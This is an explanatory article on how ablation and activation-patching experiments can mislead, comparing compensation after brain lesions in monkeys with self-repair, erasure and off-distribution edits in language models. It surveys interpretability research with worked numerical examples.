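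The tool used to perturb a brain determines how small a unit the experimenter can affect. In a network, the experimenter has to choose the unit, which may be a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction found by a method such as alignment search.

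## Why can removing an important part change so little?

Removing an important part of a network may change little because other parts can offset the loss. This happens in both brains and artificial networks, and it can make the removed part look useless.

### Monkeys that recovered while a brain area stayed silent

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a region of cortex towards the back of a monkey's brain. When a monkey decides which of two targets to look at, many LIP neurons track the evidence for one target or the other. Yet *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) describes conflicting results from experiments that perturbed LIP. Electrical stimulation produced a small bias, and cooling produced a striking one. Two studies silenced LIP with muscimol, and one found a small bias while the other found no effect.

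Jeurissen and colleagues suspected that unaffected tissue was compensating, so they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as the two muscimol studies had and followed choices trial by trial. They silenced LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys. Three received muscimol, and the fourth had an added receptor that quiets neurons in response to the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and the other two judged which of two spots had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on the left or the right.

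In the first 100 trials after silencing, every monkey chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on that side, and 80 to 100% when it was on the other. The gap narrowed over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500 in most sessions.

Recordings showed that LIP neurons stayed silent for the whole session, so LIP itself had not recovered. At the end, the team offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the same side as the silenced hemisphere. The recovery therefore seems to have been specific to the task they had been doing. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next, although the drug silenced the neurons every time.

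Anyone who tested only late trials could have concluded that LIP plays no part in these decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues therefore warn that a null result does not rule out a causal role. Conversely, Otchy and colleagues found that a sudden loss can exaggerate a causal role. Jeurissen and colleagues do not know what compensated, but it could have been spared neurons in LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere, or frontal areas with similar neurons.

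### Fast and slow compensation

Compensation can also be much faster. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers. Two monkeys judged whether dots were moving left or right. In a random half of the trials, the researchers used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, the visual area that responds to motion. They expressed each bias in the monkeys' choices as the change in motion strength (the percentage of dots moving together) that would have had the same effect.

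In the ten longest sessions, the light had an effect equivalent to 3.5 percentage points of motion strength during the first 500 trials. In later trials the effect was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Weaker suppression doesn't explain the drop, because the light cut the neurons' firing by 28% on the early trials and by 40% on the later ones.

The team also varied how long the dots moved, from about a tenth of a second to nearly a full second. Within the first 500 trials, the effect was 4.7 points when the motion was brief and only 0.6 when it lasted more than about 350 milliseconds. Long and short trials came in random order, so the monkey couldn't know at the start of a trial which kind it was, and the light suppressed early MT activity equally in both. Whatever removed the bias on long trials probably acted after the first few tenths of a second. The evidence for this difference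 is only moderate for the monkeys' choices (p = 0.04) but stronger for their confidence (p = 0.002), which the team measured by sometimes offering a small but certain reward as an alternative.

Recovery over hundreds of trials or over days leaves time for connections between neurons to change, whereas recovery within a single trial more likely comes from the same connections carrying different activity. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that downstream brain areas detect that the suppressed signal is unreliable and use other sources, at first only partway through a trial and eventually from its start. They doubt that the monkeys were learning from reward, because the monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light on.

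An artificial network with frozen weights can compensate only in the fast way, within a single run.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues (2022) found the first well-known case in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Some of the model's attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little on this task, called backup name movers, began copying the name. A third group, the negative name movers, normally lowers the right name's logit, but lowered it less after the ablation.

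Wang and colleagues suspected the backup came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. They calculated its direct effect by multiplying the layer's output by the model's final matrix, with the rescaling factor held fixed. They measured its total effect by replacing the output with the same layer's output on 15 other prompts in each test. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output.

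To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit by more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several late MLP layers had also been lowering the answer's logit in the intact model, which the team called erasure, and these layers lowered it less after the ablation.

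The team then ablated each layer in turn on all 1,209 prompts and added up the changes in later layers' direct effects. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the ablated layer had been adding 10 to the answer's logit, later layers would make up 7 of it:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation} = -10 + 7 = -3$$

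Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating it to the direct effect accounted for 92% of its variance. That figure measures how consistently compensation tracked the direct effect across prompts, not what share of the logit it restored. Almost all of the compensation at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less rather than attention layers contributing more, so the Hydra image fits poorly there.

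### Two mechanisms with the same measured effects

McGrath and colleagues use a small equation to show that compensation can come about in two ways:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Here $u$ is the input, $x$ is a component that normally copies it, so that $x = u$, and $f$ is everything downstream. The experimenter ablates the component by setting $x$ to 0. Two choices of $f$ leave the output $y$ completely unchanged:

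$$\text{erasure:}\quad f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair:}\quad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $u$ is 10. With erasure, the downstream part always subtracts whatever the component adds, so the output is 0 before and after the ablation. With self-repair, the downstream part does nothing until the component is ablated, then supplies the missing 10, so the output stays at 10.

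Versions that restore only 70% of the loss are closer to what the team measured. For erasure, let $f = -0.7x$. For backup, let $f = 0.7(u - x)$, so the downstream part restores 70% of whatever is missing.

| With $u = 10$ | Partial erasure | Partial backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| $x$ reduced to 5 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 |
| $x$ ablated | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
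| Total effect of ablating $x$ | −3 | −3 |
| Effect of ablating only $f$ | +7 | 0 |

In both networks, removing the component has a direct effect of −10 but a total effect of −3, because the downstream part makes up 7. When the component is only half removed, at $x = 5$, the downstream contribution has risen by 3.5 in both. An experimenter who records only how the downstream part changes therefore cannot tell the two networks apart. They differ in the downstream part's contribution before anything is removed, which is −7 with erasure and 0 with a backup.

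### Rescaling, and neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of the billion-weight Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

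Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but compensation for the same head ranged from almost complete on some tokens to almost none on others. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

The first is the rescaling that a transformer applies to its final vector. Some heads in the last layer of the Pythia models showed self-repair even though no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. A head that supports the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller,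 and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect and $\text{logit}$ is the correct token's original logit. Suppose this logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and the factor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component's output has changed.

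Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard this as a rough indication. The amount of rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The scaling factor shrank on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they used zeros. Zeroing another head's output sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Some apparent self-repair is therefore a side effect of rescaling, which an experimenter can remove by holding the scaling factor at its original value.

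The second mechanism is erasure by individual MLP neurons. Rushing and Nanda illustrate it with a head that adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit changes by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. They found neurons that behave like this in the final MLP layers of several models. Llama-7B's final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect.

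Which neurons compensated depended on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among a given head's ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel one another, which would make the few strong neurons only part of the explanation.

### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and their opposition weakens when the experimenter removes the signal, without any component switching on.

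The team tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a statement and answered "True" or "False". Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The team measured the verdict as the average logit across spellings of the right answer minus the average across spellings of the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core neurons, accounted for more than half of this margin. The experiments weakened the core neurons' signal and observed the effects downstream.

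Most ablation studies either remove a signal or leave it alone. Ahmad and colleagues instead place every possible replacement value on a scale. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m$ and their difference is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

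A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. At 0 the neuron has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has the value it would normally have for the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner. The midpoint is 4 and the difference is −4. If we replace the neuron's output with zero while the model reads the true statement, the dose is $2(4 - 0)/(-4) = -2$, so the edit pushes the neuron well past the value that means "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true". On the false statement, the difference is +4 and the same ablation has a dose of +2, which doubles the signal for "false". An experimenter who thinks of both edits as removal will find the results hard to reconcile.

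Replacing a head's output with its average causes a milder version of this problem. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose this would give for two name movers in GPT-2 small. The typical dose was close to 0 for both heads, but for one of them 40% of sentence pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to +1, compared with 8% for the other. This variation could explain some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda saw, because later components would compensate by different amounts on different prompts even if each followed a fixed rule. But Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this on ordinary text.

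Their proposed rule is a straight line. For a downstream direction $r$, which in most cases is a single MLP neuron, they replace its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement and record how much of the verdict margin disappears. This is its contribution, $E_r$. It is positive if the direction supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. They repeat the measurement with the core neurons held at different doses and fit

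$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the dose is 0. A direction is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it opposes the verdict more strongly as the core's signal grows, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

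One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has $\text{own}_r = -0.39$ and $\gamma_r = -0.40$. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and it no longer lowers the margin when the signal is fully reversed. Someone who ablated the core would see the neuron become less harmful and might call it a backup, even though it was only opposing the core less.

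The team chose the directions in advance from the weights alone, by looking for outputs that raise or lower words related to truth and falsehood. This avoids a weakness of earlier studies, which ablated something first and then selected whatever had changed. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

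These 68 directions all respond to the core, but their number doesn't show whether the responses are linear. To test this, the team fitted each line to the contributions at three doses (+1, 0 and −1) and used it to predict those at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance (held-out $R^2$), depending on the model. Since the new doses lie between the old ones, any smooth curve would do reasonably well. Ahmad and colleagues report that joining neighbouring measurements fits better than the line, and that a gentle curve fits better still. The response levels off beyond full reversal, and the line no longer fits there.

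The team also linked the slopes to the weights. A later unit's slope tended to be steeper when the direction it reads from more closely matched a core neuron's output direction. The team could not tell from the weights whether the slope would be positive or negative.

### Standing opposition or backup?

The gradual response is good evidence against a backup that switches on only once the signal has fallen below some level, because such a backup would stay at its resting value over the first few doses and then jump. The response is weaker evidence against a backup that compensates for however much of the signal is missing. In the table above, the downstream part gains 0.7 for every unit that $x$ loses under both partial erasure and partial backup. The two cases differ only in what that part contributes when the network is intact.

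Two measurements would distinguish a downstream component that was opposing the answer from one that was an idle backup. An experimenter can first ablate only the downstream component. The answer's logit rises if the component was opposing it and stays the same if the component was a backup. The experimenter can then lower the upstream signal in small steps to see whether the downstream response is gradual or sudden.

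Ahmad and colleagues made both measurements, and their results mostly support standing opposition on the true-or-false task. Roughly 40 of the 52 counterweights oppose the verdict in the intact model, according to the fitted lines. The others contribute almost nothing or support it. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has $\text{own}_r = 0.095$ and $\gamma_r = -0.093$, so its contribution is 0.002 in the intact model and 0.19 after full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but it looks much more like a graded backup.

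The same ambiguity affects the original backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's name-moving task. They dosed two name movers and examined ten later heads that Wang and colleagues and others had identified. Seven followed the line, including five of the backup name movers, and all seven had negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup was the release of a coupling already present in the intact model. But a head that copies names in proportion to how much of the task remains undone would also have a negative slope.

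The clearest case of opposition there is a head in layer 10 whose slope is seven times as steep as the next steepest. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads, by contrast, copy names on ordinary text, and that they start copying names when given the vector that the name movers normally receive. The backup heads can evidently copy names, and on this task they seem not to because earlier heads have already done so.

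Both mechanisms therefore likely exist, and opposition likely accounts for more of what researchers have called self-repair than the name suggests. Ahmad and colleagues caution that their ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for whole models, because they studied one verdict at one token position, plus the name-moving task, and chose directions with outputs related to truth and falsehood. They also say that their results do not rule out a component that has no influence in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

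Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the directions they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with an opposite one instead of deleting it, so the final vector did not necessarily get shorter.

### Why would a network tolerate damage?

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that language models can survive ablation because training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it. Otherwise, the ability would seem to waste weights, since nobody ablates a model in ordinary use.

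Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work iteratively, each improving a draft of the answer held in the vector it receives. If an earlier layer has written a signal that a name needs copying, the first head able to copy it does so and removes the signal. If the experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head copies the name, without having to be a dedicated spare. In support, they describe a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. They also note that later layers do not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, and that some circuits are probably too complex for a later layer to repeat.

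Information in the input may also be redundant. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers only on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then tested whether the models could predict the next number after some of the earlier ones were corrupted. The larger of the two models was still right half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted. An arithmetic sequence with several terms missing usually still determines the next term, so the model could succeed by using the terms that were left.

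In activation patching, restoring the clean activation at a corrupted position in the first layer changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring it at an uncorrupted position. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal when averaged across layers.

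Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. Still, the experiment shows that a network can tolerate damage it was not trained to handle. It also suggests another reason why an ablation may have little effect. If the text repeats information, other components may supply what the ablated one would have carried.

The closest parallel to the monkeys' slow recovery is further training, which changes the weights. When Garg and Beck continued training their larger model on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the level of corruption at which it got half the answers right rose from 40% to 90%. Its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The parallel is loose because the damage was to the input, not the network.

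### What a small ablation effect means

A small total effect means that, for the prompts and replacement value tested, the output depends little on the component once the rest of the network has responded. Whether this understates the component's importance depends on what made the effect small.

Erasure and backup can both explain the ablation with a direct effect of −10 and a total effect of −3. Under erasure, the intact output was only 3 because the downstream part had already cancelled the other 7. The total effect then fairly measures what the component added to the answer, and the direct effect exaggerates it. Under backup, the intact output was 10, all of it from the component. The total effect then understates what the component did in normal operation, though it correctly predicts the effect of losing the component.

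The direct effect cannot replace the total effect as a measure of importance. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating the earliest layers had large total effects even though these layers had almost no direct effect, because they work by supplying information to later layers. A component whose direct and total effects are both small on some prompts could still matter on others. A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Some of the heads that Rushing and Nanda ablated helped on certain tokens and hurt on others.

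Rushing and Nanda think that circuit discovery can often tolerate this compensation, because it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If one head has 50 times the effect of another, losing 70% of its measured effect still leaves it with 15 times the other's effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, as are components in narrow tasks where the compensation happens to be complete. McGrath and colleagues are more worried about automated searches that ablate one component after another, because after the first few ablations the search is ranking components in a network that has already compensated.

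An experimenter with full access can avoid most of these mistakes by reporting both the direct and total effects for each prompt, and by recording the activity of later components before and after the ablation. If a later component becomes active only after the ablation, the experimenter can ablate both components together to see whether the behaviour then fails, but the number of such groups soon becomes too large to test them all.

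## Do interventions put a network in states it never reaches by itself?

Even an exact ablation or patch can push a network off-distribution, outside the states it reaches on ordinary inputs. Training fits the later layers to the activations that earlier layers actually send them, and does little to determine how they respond to other values. The later layers still produce an output when the network is off-distribution, but that output may reveal nothing about how the network normally works.

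Suppose a neuron $x$ always lies near 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations. Suppose also that a later unit computes

$$u = \max(0,\ 3 - x)$$

On ordinary inputs, $x$ almost never falls below 3, so $u$ stays at 0. The weight $w$ that carries $u$ onward then has no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. Setting $x$ to zero raises $u$ to 3, which adds $3w$ downstream. An experimenter who saw the output change would conclude that $x$ matters, even though the change came from a weight that training hadn't corrected. Replacing $x$ with its average of 5 keeps $u$ at 0.

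### What to put in a component's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or can conflict with signals from other components and put the network in states that training never covered. Researchers measuring a component's importance usually want the effect of deletion, but the measured loss includes both effects.

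Suppose a component outputs +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, each half the time, and that this value alone makes the logit of the right verb form 3 higher than that of the wrong one. The model then gives the right form a probability of 95%, for a loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) of 0.05. If we replace the value with one from a random sentence, it is wrong half the time, and the loss on those sentences is 3.05, so the average loss is 1.55. If we replace it with 0, the model gives each form a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Neither replacement carries any information about the subject, so the extra 0.86 comes from spoofing.

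Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least damage. For a component $A$ in a model $M$, with loss $\mathcal{L}$ measured against the intact model's own predictions, it uses

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\ M(X)\big)$$

where $M_A(X, a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ with the component set to $a$. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. The proof is short. Drawing a replacement at random amounts to picking one constant after another, and the average loss over many constants can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

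They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's name-moving task. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as replacing the component's output with zeros, 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean, and 17.7% as much as replacing it with its value from a random input. If the extra loss from the other methods is spoofing, as they argue, spoofing makes up nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

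Many studies instead take the replacement from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. On this measure, matched inputs came close to optimal ablation, which did 88.9% as much damage as they did for the median component. But researchers have to construct a suitable match for every input, and because the match shares most of its words with the original, the replacement may still carry useful information.

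Optimal ablation needs no partners, but no formula gives $a^{*}$, so a program has to find it by gradient descent, separately for each component and task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and allows up to 1,000 training steps per component. The definition also allows $a^{*}$ to be a value the component never outputs, as in the verb example, where the best constant is 0.

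Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* defends replacing a component's activations with values from random inputs. Researchers who say a component doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. A value from a random input tests this directly, because it keeps the usual spread of activations and breaks only their link with the current input. Researchers don't usually mean that later layers ignore the component, since enormous values would then be harmless replacements, and in practice they would wreck the model.

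These arguments don't conflict, because the replacements answer different questions:

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? | Often far from any natural value |
| Mean | What happens if only its constant part remains? | The mean may never occur |
| Random input | Does its link with the current input matter? | Inserts false information |
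| Matched input | Does it carry this particular difference? | Someone must construct the pairs |
| Optimal constant | How well can the rest of the model do without its information? | Needs training, and may be unnatural |

A single method can also be mild on one prompt and severe on another, which is what Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale measures.

### Natural parts in unnatural combinations

An activation copied from another input is one the network produces naturally, but the rest of the network is still processing the original input. Grant and colleagues prove that this combination can fall outside the network's natural distribution even when both inputs are ordinary.

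Suppose two neurons' natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ from the origin and so outside the disc. Each value occurs naturally, but the network never produces the pair. If the states fill the disc evenly, only roughly one random swap in ten lands outside.

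By their general theorem, swaps always stay within the natural set if and only if each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. If a set is closed under swaps, we can build any combination of these values by starting from one natural state and copying in the other coordinates one at a time, each from a natural state that has the value we want. Every swap produces another natural state, so the final combination is natural too. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. A disc does not have it, and neither does a tilted ellipse, the typical shape for two correlated neurons.

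Alignment search swaps coordinates after a rotation, so the same condition applies to the rotated coordinates. The rotation can help if it finds variables that vary freely, but gradient descent selects it for how well the swaps produce the predicted answers, not for finding such variables.

Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence, or gap between edited and natural states, for three common methods. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They tested it on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 100 contexts. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared 2,000 rewritten activations from one layer of the same model with natural ones. The third was a version of alignment search, which they tested on a model with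 7 billion weights, using 1,000 edited states.

The paper's main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger between edited and natural states than between two sets of natural states. The paper does not conclude from this that the methods are invalid. It also cites published experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, where the divergence could be much greater.

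Some studies now check whether their edits keep activations within natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steered, patched and added noise to activations in the Gemma 3 model. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Most pairs of natural activations had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000 and length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The study concludes that its edits stayed well within natural variation. The lengths support this, but the reported similarities don't establish it, because a similarity of 0.992 would be above 0.99 and still below the range for most natural pairs.

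Such whole-vector measures can also miss a large change in one coordinate. If the neuron that lies near 5 belongs to an activation vector of length 100, setting it to zero gives a vector that has a cosine similarity of 0.9987 with the original and is about 0.1% shorter. Both figures fall inside the natural ranges for Gemma 3, even though the neuron has moved ten standard deviations.

A different check compares the edit with random edits of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) moves activations along a direction associated with the language of the text, by up to 30 times the average difference between two languages, and repeats this with random directions. If only the chosen direction changes the language, general damage is an unlikely explanation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* has a similar control: its edits disturbed several token positions by similar amounts but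 had their effect at only one. Neither control rules out that the edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use.

### When divergence matters

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a change $v$ that the next weight matrix $W$ maps to zero:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

Divergence can also be harmless when later layers respond to a variable only coarsely. Suppose they use only the sign of a variable $b$. Normally, $b$ is about 2 when another variable $a$ is low and about 5 when $a$ is high. Swapping in $b = 2$ while $a$ is high creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but $b$ is still positive, so the output stays the same.

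Pernicious divergence changes which route produces the output. Grant and colleagues build a small network in which an edit switches on a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Four inputs feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the three is above 0, and "B" otherwise. The two natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only $u_2$. The two natural states of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of the three, so $u_3$ is inactive in all four natural states.

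Mean-difference patching adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Applied to the two B states, it gives:

| Edited state | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch succeeds both times, but the first success comes entirely from $u_3$, which plays no part in any natural decision. The second edited state is also unnatural, but it produces its answer through $u_1$, which the network ordinarily uses. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would miss this and conclude that the added direction carries the difference between A and B as the network represents it.

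Grant and colleagues confirm the diagnosis by moving the edited state back to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The first edited state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), $u_3$ turns off, and the network no longer answers "A". However, the second edited state moves to the same point and also no longer produces "A", although its answer never depended on $u_3$. The point is the average of the two genuine A states, yet the network classifies it as B, so a mixture of natural states can itself be unnatural.

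An edit can have a second kind of hidden effect, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the example with a third answer, "C", whose score rises with a number supplied by the context. After the first edit above, the network answers "A" when this number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher. Without the edit, the network answers "C" only when the number is above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low numbers would think the edit only turned "B" into "A". Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

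Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If the claim is only that adding a certain vector makes the model answer "A", it doesn't matter how the vector produces that answer. But producing the answer through $u_3$ is no evidence that the model normally uses the vector's direction to distinguish A from B. Some experiments require an unnatural state, such as those that test whether later layers ignore a direction.

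Distance alone therefore can't distinguish harmless cases from pernicious ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations that lie far from natural ones, then labels them harmless if the patch had a small effect and pernicious if it had a large one. This is a useful warning, but an edit that overshoots can still have its large effect through the normal route, as the second edited state did.

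Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and found that distance at the edited site poorly predicted which successful edits relied on those pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits made with standard methods depended heavily on pushing later neurons outside their usual ranges. This suggests the problem is uncommon on the simple grammar and name tasks they used, though their check would miss unnatural combinations of values that are each within the usual range.

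### The price of staying natural

Causal scrubbing, one of several methods proposed to keep edited states closer to natural ones, builds every replacement from activations that the model produced on real inputs. The experimenter writes down a hypothesis about what each component computes. If, under the hypothesis, a component computes only whether the first number in a list exceeds 3, then its activation on a list starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on a list starting with 8. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. The method makes all the permitted swaps at once, working back from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

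Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. On a scale from 0% (the result of shuffling the right answers) to 100% (the intact model), versions of their hypothesis recovered between 72% and 88%, and the most detailed version recovered the least. For a model that continues repeated sequences of text, the standard account of the responsible attention heads recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow through more routes raised this to 86%.

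Causal scrubbing uses activations from real inputs but combines them in ways the network would not by itself. A single run testing the most detailed bracket hypothesis could combine activations from 51 inputs. The method can also accept a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in the list is always +1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Swapping that number leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes perfectly. Checking the error on individual inputs would expose the mistake.

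One of the method's developers later said that few others had adopted it because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. In the developer's view, the explanations look bad because they are bad.

Grant and colleagues' own remedy changes how alignment search chooses its transformation. For each swap, they collect natural states in which the proposed algorithm's variables have the values they should have after the swap, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The counterfactual-latent loss then penalises the distance between the edited state $\hat{h}$ and this target:

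$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},\ h_{\text{CL}})$$

In the model with 7 billion weights, adding a small amount of this loss to the usual objective reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the loss used alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. Transformations with less divergence were also more accurate on classes not used in the search. Across 30 searches, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes, and each extra 0.1 of divergence was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 3 percentage points.

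The method needs natural examples of every combination of values that a swap can create. The 7-billion-weight model's dataset had few such examples, so the team generated a matching text for each swap. The target is also an average, so it has the weakness shown in the A and B example. The loss reduces all divergence, whether or not it is harmful. Grant and colleagues say this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

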